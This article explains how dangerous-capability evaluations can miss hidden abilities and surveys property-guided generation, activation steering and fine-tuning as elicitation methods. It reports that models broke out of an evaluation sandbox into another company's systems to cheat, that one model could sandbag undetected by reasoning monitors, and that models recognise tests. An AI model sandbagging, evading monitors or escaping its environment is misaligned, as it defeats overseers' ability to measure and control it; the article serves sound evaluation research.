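# Property-guided generation as a way to find hidden dangerous capabilities in AI models

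## What do dangerous-capability evaluations measure, and what can they miss?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or with the development of a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations, and companies rely on the results to decide how tightly to guard a model and whether to release it. A well-known weakness of these tests is that they can fail to bring out a capability the model has, which makes the model look safer than it is. Property-guided generation, which steers a model's output toward a stated property instead of asking for the output in a prompt or training the model on example answers, is one possible way to look for capabilities that ordinary tests miss. Whether it helps depends on what the tests measure and how they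 can miss a capability.

### What the tests ask, and what depends on the answer

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not necessarily a dangerous one. Whether a capability is dangerous therefore depends heavily on who is using the model. Technical advice about nuclear weapons helps a novice very little, because the novice still lacks materials and facilities, but it may save time for a state that has both.

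The choice of task matters just as much. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of people with only the internet of writing a feasible virology protocol. It also cites a 153-person trial in a working laboratory, in which AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multi-stage work. Writing a feasible protocol is therefore at best indirect evidence that someone can carry out the laboratory work.

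Almost every evaluation relies on an inference like this, from a task that testers can safely run to the harm they care about. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, breaks the process into four steps. The developer specifies a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the best performance it can out of the model on that proxy, and extrapolates from the score to the original risk. For example, if the worry is that a model will plant backdoors (hidden weaknesses) in the developer's software, the measure of risk might be the number of backdoors it would insert over a whole deployment. The proxy would be a set of programming problems in which a red team (people playing the attacker) prompts the model to slip backdoors past a monitor. The developer would then estimate from the results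 how many might get through in real use.

Companies can base major decisions on the results of these evaluations. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this threshold, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further testing had convinced the company that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and it planned to open the most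 advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers first. If the evaluations had underestimated Astra, the company would have had much less reason to take these precautions.

### Why a failed attempt gives only a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompt, tools, budget and number of tries it was given. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. Testers observe only performance, so a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Decisions based on these evaluations usually require an upper bound, and Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces one. To treat a score as an upper bound, testers also need to argue that they tried hard enough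 to get the model to succeed.

Chance alone can defeat a test. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If 30% is the true success rate, a single attempt would have missed the capability 70% of the time, and three attempts would all have failed about a third of the time. In general, if a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is

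(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an output appears once in a thousand samples, a hundred samples will miss it about 90% of the time. After *n* failures and no successes, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so a hundred straight failures are still compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts. The limit also applies only to the setup the testers used. A better prompt or a larger budget may give a different success rate, and testers can infer little about that rate from the hundred failures.

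### What a model can do, tends to do and refuses to do

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. Refusal is narrower than either and means that the model declines a request, whether or not it could have carried it out.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard model from psychological testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

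P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's capability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how sharply success rises as capability passes difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can, so the researchers multiply a rising curve by a falling one to get a curve that peaks over an ideal range. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless model picks the last option and an over-cautious one the first, though both may be able to do the sum. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that propensity tests often mix up tendency with capability, or with refusal, when the tasks vary in difficulty, so they made their own test questions easy.

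OpenAI's figures for Astra separate capability, refusal and propensity unusually well. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the capability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built its propensity test after an incident in July 2026. Models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The new test gives a model very hard tasks and places tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The refusal and propensity results concern when Astra would attack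 a network, and they don't mean it is less able to do so.

Testers who want to measure capability therefore try to keep refusals from affecting the results. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models when it ran them on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). If the safeguards had been on, Sol's failures could have reflected unwillingness as easily as inability. Testers can never separate the two perfectly, though, and Redwood Research concedes that it has no precise way to tell skills from propensities.

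### Elicitation and its two purposes

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test shows and what the model can do with better elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and using scaffolds, which are programs that lead the model through repeated rounds of work. AISI puts the gains on a par with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. A statement that a model cannot do something is therefore hard to interpret on its own. *Frontier Lag (2026)* argues that unless such a statement explains how the model was elicited, it describes only a testing configuration.

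How hard testers should try depends on what they want to rule out. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes that call for similar techniques.

*Human-bounding elicitation* estimates how much a human adversary could get out of the model by prompting it, adding tools to it or training it further. A red team stands in for the adversary, and the result is convincing if the team is at least as capable as the people it represents. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but not the whole community of open-source developers. That community will keep inventing better techniques after the test, so the model's developer has to repeat the evaluation as those techniques improve.

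*Generalization-bounding elicitation* is meant to estimate what the model itself might do in deployment on inputs that the test did not contain, even if nobody has bad intentions. For example, a model might do a task poorly when the prompt looks like a test and well when it looks like real work. The developer builds a stand-in, a version of the model meant to behave at least as dangerously as the original might in deployment. Judging whether the stand-in is good enough is much harder, because the developer can't settle it by comparing staff and skills. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation in such cases "a messy empirical question".

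### How a capability stays hidden

A model can score zero out of a hundred because it lacks the capability, or for at least five other reasons.

An evaluation can miss a capability because the testers used poor prompts or tools. *Frontier Lag* credits the testing organisation Apollo Research with observing that models that fail when given a bare question often succeed with tools and a scaffold. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. Testers may also look for the wrong strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. Redwood Research infers that a model may do worse than it could if it is pushed to work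 like a human.

Evaluations can miss a dangerous capability if the model refuses to do the test tasks. Companies can give testers a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to decline harmful requests, but even this version may retain some aversion to dangerous tasks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes one company's promise to overcome refusals with prompting, fine-tuning and tools, but finds that the company offers no evidence that these efforts match what real attackers would do.

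*Rarity* can cause an evaluation to miss a dangerous output, because the model produces it so seldom that a sample of ordinary size does not contain it. The formula above fully explains this kind of miss without anyone having hidden the output.

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation by a model that has the capability being tested. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks (2026)* separates it from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, and distinguishes cases that developers induce on purpose from cases that emerge from what the model has learned. A model that sandbags on its own initiative would need some evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, whether or not it says so, that it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press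 release for an international expert report, describes some models as able to tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Redwood Research judged, when it wrote its essay, that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging. That judgement now looks dated, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform strategically without being detected by the monitors that read its written reasoning. But OpenAI obtained this result by pushing the model to evade the monitors, so it shows that Astra is able to sandbag, not that it is inclined to.

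A model's safety score can improve while its dangerous capabilities stay the same. *FUSE (2026)*, a framework for testing models on chemical, biological and cyber risks, warns that this can happen when a developer optimises for the number of refusals or adds a filter in front of the model. Anyone who gets around the filter, or obtains the model without it, also gets the capability.

Sandbagging is the hardest of these to study outside controlled experiments, because a tester who sees a low score does not know what the model could have scored. Researchers therefore test their methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging (2025)* used models trained to underperform unless a trigger was present, such as a password in the prompt. Each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password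 than without it, and the password could not contain any help with the task. An elicitation method succeeds if it recovers the missing points without the password.

Models trained to underperform may be a poor analogy for a model that came to sandbag on its own, which might do so through a different mechanism and respond differently to the same method. Redwood Research thinks success across several dissimilar model organisms would do much to address this concern. It also raises a problem that using more varied models would not solve. Researchers can check recovery only up to a level of performance they have already seen, so they cannot use a capability that nobody has elicited as the benchmark.

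### What the evaluator can reach

An evaluator's access to the model affects which of these causes they can investigate. The text a model produces is the last stage of a long calculation. The model's weights are the numbers fixed by training, and its activations are the numbers it computes from a given input. It uses these to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

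| Access | What the evaluator can see or change | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Better prompts, tools, repeated sampling, grading of finished outputs |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each possible next token | Estimating how likely an output is without waiting for it to appear |
| Activations | Internal values during generation | Looking for signs of a hidden capability; with permission to change the values, steering the output |
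| Weights | The trained model itself | Further training of any kind, and direct changes to the model |

Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Their grey-box category includes a limited view of activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which a company can offer through an interface without handing over the weights. White-box access can also mean, more broadly, any access to weights or activations. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* reports that third-party evaluators currently tend to have black-box access, which leaves them dependent on sampling, and sampling cannot cover all possible inputs. Deeper access gives evaluators more ways to find what sampling misses, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a careless or malicious evaluator could also leak more, including methods of bypassing the model's safeguards.

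## What is property-guided generation?

Property-guided generation steers a model toward outputs that have a stated property, without giving it a target answer to copy. The property might be that a poem rhymes, that a program passes its tests or that the answer to a puzzle is correct. The method requires a way to recognise the property, usually a property classifier (a model or rule that scores how well an output meets it), but doesn't require knowing a successful output beforehand. Testers looking for a hidden capability can often recognise a successful output without already having one, because checking that a program works, for example, is usually easier than writing it.

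### The formula

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe guidance as a change to the probabilities of a model's outputs:

σ(*s*) = *p*(*s*)φ(*s*) / *Z*.

Here *s* is a complete output, and *p*(*s*) is the probability that the target model produces it from a given prompt without guidance. The score φ(*s*) is zero or a positive number, and it is higher the more of the property the output has. The result, σ(*s*), is the probability of the same output under guidance. Multiplying probabilities by scores gives numbers that no longer add up to 1, so the formula divides them by their total,

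*Z* = Σ *p*(*s*)φ(*s*),

where the sum runs over every possible output.

Suppose a model is given a hard puzzle. It declines with probability 0.90, gives a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.099, and gives the right answer with probability 0.001. A classifier scores these outputs 0, 0.001, and 1, respectively.

| Output | Unguided probability *p* | Score φ | *p* × φ | Guided probability σ |
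|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Plausible wrong answer | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.000099 | about 9% |
| Right answer | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | about 91% |

The products add up to *Z* = 0.001099. Dividing each product by this total raises the right answer's share from 0.1% to about 91%, with the same prompt and weights. The result is sensitive to classifier errors. Wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, so if the classifier scored them 0.01 instead of 0.001, the right answer's share would fall to about 50%.

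*Z* is the average score of the unguided model's outputs. If the score is a plain yes or no (1 or 0), *Z* is the probability that the unguided model shows the property. In the puzzle, scoring wrong answers 0 would make *Z* exactly 0.001. All the guided outputs would then be right, but so would those of any model that could ever produce the right answer. Similarly, if a classifier keeps only the correct code, a program that guesses four-digit codes at random will seem to get it right every time. Only its *Z* of one in ten thousand would show that it was guessing. Testers therefore need some idea of *Z*, as well as the successful outputs, to know whether a model has a capability and not just whether the classifier can recognise a success.

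A real language model has too many possible outputs to add up, so nobody can compute *Z* directly or write out the guided distribution and sample from it. Practical methods approximate this distribution, and they differ in when they apply the score.

### Choosing among finished outputs

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The model writes whole outputs, and the tester keeps each one with a probability equal to its score (for scores between 0 and 1). The kept outputs follow σ exactly, but getting one takes 1/*Z* attempts on average, or about 910 in the puzzle.

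In best-of-*K* sampling, the model writes a fixed number of outputs, *K*, and the tester keeps the one with the highest score. AISI already counts this as ordinary elicitation. It works only if a good output is among the *K*, and even a hundred attempts are unlikely to include the puzzle's right answer. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a ranking method of this kind as a baseline for controlling topic and tone. The baseline worked moderately well in some cases and poorly in others.

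Both methods need only the model's text, so even evaluators with the least access can use them. They are also wasteful, because a model that starts to decline in its first sentence still writes the rest of the refusal before the classifier rejects it.

### Reweighting each token

Language models write one token at a time, so guidance can also act at every token. Bayes' rule shows how:

P(next token | text so far, property) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(property | text so far and next token).

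The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from the target model. The second factor is a forecast of whether the finished text will have the property if that token comes next. With perfect forecasts, choosing tokens this way would reproduce σ exactly.

In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a classifier to make these forecasts. They cut finished texts off at various points and labelled each fragment by whether the whole text had the property. During generation, FUDGE multiplies the model's token probabilities by the classifier's forecasts and rescales the products to sum to 1.

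Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on couplets. Given the first line of the closing couplet of a Shakespeare sonnet, the model had to write a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from OpenAI, never succeeded unaided. A version fine-tuned for the task succeeded 21% of the time, and GPT-2 Medium with FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. FUDGE used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, trained on ten million texts written by GPT-2. Those texts contained essentially no correct couplets, so the guidance brought together three properties that the model had almost never combined. However, the lines became less fluent, and the automatic check was narrow enough that only 45% of Shakespeare's own second lines passed.

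Running a classifier on every candidate token can be slow, because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a small language model that writes differently depending on a label, such as "positive" or "negative". It classifies every candidate at once by comparing the probabilities the small model gives each token under the two labels. GeDi raised the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds when guiding a model more than four times its size. Comparing the labels also cancels out whatever they have in common, so GeDi, though trained on film reviews, could set the tone of a passage from a book without turning it into a film review.

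Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two small models instead, an "expert" trained on text with the wanted property and an "anti-expert" trained on text without it. DExperts makes a token more likely if the expert gives it a high probability and less likely if the anti-expert does. In one test, GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations for each of many harmless prompts. DExperts cut the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic from 52% to about 13%. It achieved a similar reduction with GPT-3, even though OpenAI's interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Later methods adjust token probabilities in other ways. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) describes one of them, BOLT, which adds learned biases to the numbers from which the model calculates those probabilities.

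In practice the forecasts are imperfect, and such methods have no built-in way to correct the resulting errors. If an early forecast is wrong, the model may produce an opening that doesn't lead to the desired property, and it can't revise that opening within the same output.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this risk by developing many partial outputs in parallel. At each step it adds a token to every one and weights each by how promising it now looks. It then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so it keeps promising partial outputs, sometimes in several copies, and drops poor ones. Zhao and colleagues describe their version as a probabilistic extension of best-of-*K*.

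The difficulty is that φ scores only finished outputs. Zhao and colleagues therefore train *twist functions*, which estimate from a partial output how well the finished output will score. The ideal twist function at step *t* is

ψ*ₜ*(text so far) ∝ Σ *p*(continuation | text so far) φ(whole output).

It is the average final score over all possible continuations, each counted according to how likely the unguided model is to write it. When the target model chooses the tokens, the weight of a partial output is ψ*ₜ*/ψ*ₜ*₋₁, the factor by which the latest token changed the forecast.

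In the puzzle, the expected score is about 0.0011 before the model has written anything. Suppose its first few words determine whether it declines. If it declines, the expected score falls to 0. If it attempts an answer, the expected score rises tenfold to about 0.011, because attempts make up only a tenth of all outputs. The procedure drops the refusals and copies the attempts, so about one in a hundred of the outputs it continues is right, instead of about one in a thousand.

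The weights at the last step use the true score φ rather than a forecast, so the procedure's estimate of *Z* is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many runs, even when the twist functions are poor. Poor twist functions do make a single run less reliable. The framework also covers FUDGE, whose classifier amounts to one way of learning a twist function.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method on TinyStories, a small model that writes simple children's stories. They tried to generate stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such stories by rejection sampling can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. When they used the twist functions only to choose which partial stories to keep, the method needed a large number of samples to give accurate results. When they also used the functions to influence the choice of each token, it needed orders of magnitude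 fewer samples, and copying and dropping partial stories no longer made much difference.

Zhao and colleagues can also check how well the guidance has worked. With one exact sample from σ, they can calculate both an upper and a lower bound on the logarithm of *Z*. If the bounds are close, the guided outputs must be close to the intended distribution. The toxic stories suited this check because the researchers could find exact samples by brute force. Testers searching for a capability nobody has seen may not have an exact sample.

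### Steering the activations

Activation steering acts earlier in the calculation, by changing the model's internal activations while it generates. An early example is the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has the same goal as the formula above, which multiplies the model's own probability by the probability that the text has the wanted attribute. At each token, a small classifier reads the activations and estimates whether the text has the attribute. PPLM changes the activations slightly in the direction that raises this estimate fastest, repeats this several times, and then recalculates the probabilities of the next token. Dathathri and colleagues warn that without restraints this process soon produces unrealistic text that scores well only on the classifier, so they added terms that keep the text close to what the unmodified model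 would write.

PPLM was slow, taking about 3.1 seconds per token in Krause and colleagues' test. It can also use only what its classifier can detect in the activations. It produced no correct couplets in Yang and Klein's experiment. They found that its classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor, and suggested that this information was hard to extract from the layer the classifiers used.

Much later steering work replaces the repeated calculation with a fixed direction. Researchers record a model's activations on text that expresses a concept and on text that does not, and find a vector *v* that separates the two, for example by subtracting one average from the other. During generation they change each chosen activation *h* to

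*h*′ = *h* + ε*v*,

where ε sets the strength and a negative ε suppresses the concept. The method is simple but brittle. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method steered the model successfully toward about 95% of the concepts, while earlier methods managed fewer than half. In one comparison, merely changing the token whose activations they used to find the direction took the success rate for fears from about 10% to about 75%. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model has no internal representation of a concept, much as a failed prompt is weak evidence that it lacks a capability.

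Directions for several attributes can also interfere when researchers combine them. To deal with this, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) return to PPLM's approach in *Beyond Linear Steering*. They train one classifier to recognise many attributes in the activations and follow its gradients during generation. A separate classifier, also applied to activations, rated their method at least as strong as two alternatives at conveying tones and debating styles. An AI judge that read the text agreed in only 10 of 15 comparisons, even though the researchers had picked cases where the classifier measured the largest differences. The method may change the activations more than it changes the text.

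Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) combine steering with training in *MetaSteer*. They train a small set of additional weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and these weights shift the model's activations differently depending on the context. MetaSteer works on concepts that were not in its training data, without further training. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can express a concept while following an instruction, it scored higher overall than prompting on all six models, but it followed the instruction less well than prompting did on five of them.

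Activation steering fits the formula only loosely. Adding a vector changes the model's output distribution, but the result isn't guaranteed to be *p*(*s*)φ(*s*)/*Z* for any score the tester has in mind. The tester also can't infer from the steered model's success rate how often the original model would have succeeded.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same frame

The formula also shows how guidance differs from more familiar ways of changing a model's output. A prompt changes what the model's probabilities are conditioned on. A new prompt that makes the puzzle look like routine homework may reduce the chance of a refusal from 90% to 10%. But the tester has to find that prompt, and prompting doesn't specifically push the model toward correct answers.

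Fixed-target fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make a given set of answers more likely. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this kind of training as reducing the distance between the model's distribution and that of the training examples. The method requires examples, and testers may have none for a capability beyond their own expertise.

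Reinforcement learning needs only a score. In the common form that Korbak and colleagues analyse, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model).

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the original one, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best possible result has the same form as guided generation:

σ(*s*) = *p*(*s*) exp(*r*(*s*)/β) / *Z*,

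where *r*(*s*) is the reward. The exponential is never zero, so training of this kind makes unrewarded outputs less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the right answer to the puzzle earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If β is small enough for the exponential to multiply the right answer's weight by 999, the right answer reaches 50%, while refusals still make up 45%. With no penalty at all, the best strategy is to put all the probability on whichever outputs earn the highest reward, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the model can then collapse into repeating a single one.

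| Method | What the tester supplies | What changes | What the method aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | New input text | What the model responds to | The model's own distribution, given the new prompt |
| Fixed-target fine-tuning | Example answers | The weights | A distribution close to the examples |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | A score | The weights | The original distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the score |
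| Reweighting or selecting outputs | A score | The choice of tokens or outputs | *p*(*s*)φ(*s*)/*Z* |
| Activation steering | A direction, or a classifier that reads activations | The activations | More of an attribute, often with no exact target distribution |

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Guidance can fail because the score does not capture the property, or because the method does not get close to the distribution that the score defines. Zhao and colleagues measured the second kind of failure for toxic stories, using a target that favoured toxicity less strictly than the 99% threshold. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, was better at avoiding outputs that the target distribution made unlikely, while guidance with twist functions was better at covering the outputs it made likely. For a tester worried about missing a capability,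 failing to cover part of the target is probably the more serious error.

### What reweighting cannot reach

If *p*(*s*) is zero, *p*(*s*)φ(*s*) is also zero whatever the score, so exact reweighting cannot produce anything to which the model gives no probability. Probabilities of exactly zero usually come from the sampling procedure rather than the model. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that the last step of a language model's calculation gives every token a positive probability. But FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely tokens at each step, and DExperts discards unlikely tokens before it applies its experts, so neither can bring back a discarded token.

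More often, the obstacle is that success has a tiny but nonzero probability. Reweighting can make these successes common if the method can reach them. When the score is a yes or no, reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. For example, a solution that makes up 1% of the unguided model's correct answers will also make up 1% of the guided model's correct answers.

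Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and found that training often made a model less likely to solve a problem within a given number of attempts. In theory, exact reweighting toward correct answers can never do this. One model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, gained 48 questions that its base model had never solved within the allotted attempts, but lost 175 that the base model had solved. A tester who looked only at first attempts could easily miss such losses. On a leg-counting task, an earlier version of ProRL solved 28% of questions at the first attempt, against 4% for its base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved only 30%, against 40% for the base model.

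A solution that disappears in this way may still be within the model's ability. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) used arithmetic problems with several kinds of solution to distinguish failing to start a valid solution from starting one and making a mistake. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model less likely to take the first step. When the researchers inserted a minimal opening into the model's own failed attempts, the model reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time. In such cases, guidance that changes only a few early tokens could have a large effect.

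Researchers disagree about how far training can take a model beyond what it could already do. *SAGE* (2026) offers a proof that standard reinforcement learning of this kind cannot give a non-negligible probability to a correct solution unless the original model already did, and proposes adding a guide function to training to get around this limit. The 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained do not necessarily contradict the proof, because its base model may have been able to solve them too rarely for the researchers to notice. Fixed-target fine-tuning depends less on the model's existing outputs because its examples can come from elsewhere. Wu and colleagues compared methods on six mathematics benchmarks. On four of them, a reinforcement learning method reduced the number of questions a model could solve within 256 attempts, while fixed-target fine-tuning did not reduce it on any. But fine-tuning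 can also teach a model something new, so success afterward does not prove that the model already had the capability.

Activation steering raises a similar problem, because the steered model no longer performs the same calculation as the original. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under realistic assumptions, steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt could produce. This is roughly because prompts correspond to scattered points in a continuous space of possible activations, and adding a vector to one point almost never lands exactly on another. In experiments on three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), they also failed to find prompts that reproduced the steered states.

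The proof concerns exact internal states, though, and two different states can lead to the same words. A prompt might therefore still produce the answer that steering revealed, but Mishra and colleagues caution against assuming that such a prompt exists. If an evaluator obtains a dangerous output by steering, anyone who can change the model's activations could do the same, including every user of an open-weight model. The evaluator needs separate evidence to show that users who can only type prompts could also obtain it.

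## How much do prompting and fine-tuning reveal?

Guided generation is useful to evaluators only if it finds capabilities that simpler methods miss. Evaluators can already rewrite the prompt, give the model better tools and more computing power, or train it further. Each can raise a model's score enough to change a decision about releasing it, so guided generation has to outperform these methods, not just a single plain question.

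### Gains without training

Even the format of a question affects the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scored 90% on a social bias benchmark when it chose from listed answers, and 99% on the same questions without the list. It also cites earlier work in which reordering the options shifted multiple-choice accuracy by 13% to 75%.

Scaffolds can matter as much. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. One scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, another made the model write a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, or 14 points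 apart when those runs counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. The simple loop also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap.

Starace cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues that found a similar difference in programming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. *Frontier Lag* reports that METR, a testing organisation, found that elicitation makes more difference on some tasks than moving from one version of a model to the next. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others, and it treats its published results as lower bounds.

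Larger token budgets also reveal more capabilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when allowed 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million. Attempts under the higher limit cost about $10 on average. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

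A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed AISI's 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

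The gains vary widely by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with larger budgets than usual and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Tokens, usual limit → new limit | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated submissions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
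| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The last two columns overlap because both come from the same runs. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, and gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam differed widely between models. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. When AISI instead raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%.

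McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, or, on HealthBench, scored its best one. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a user would need a way to pick the right submission. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam. There, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when it did not. This yes-or-no signal plays much the same role as a property classifier, so a fair test of guided generation would give the ordinary model the same scorer, computing budget and number of attempts as the guided one.

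### A capability with a known ceiling

These gains show that the earlier tests were too weak, but not whether the latest test is strong enough, because nobody knows the model's best possible performance. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding capabilities they had already measured.

The researchers trained a capable model of about 7 billion parameters on two sets of examples. In one set, each problem came with a password and a strong answer. In the other, there was no password, and the answer came from a weaker model, often with about 1 billion parameters. The resulting model performs well with the password and imitates the weaker model without it.

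The main tasks were writing programs, solving competition math problems, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help, and neither did guessing the password unless the guess was very close. But Greenblatt and colleagues had not tried hard to make the models resist prompts, so they consider these models a poor test of prompting methods.

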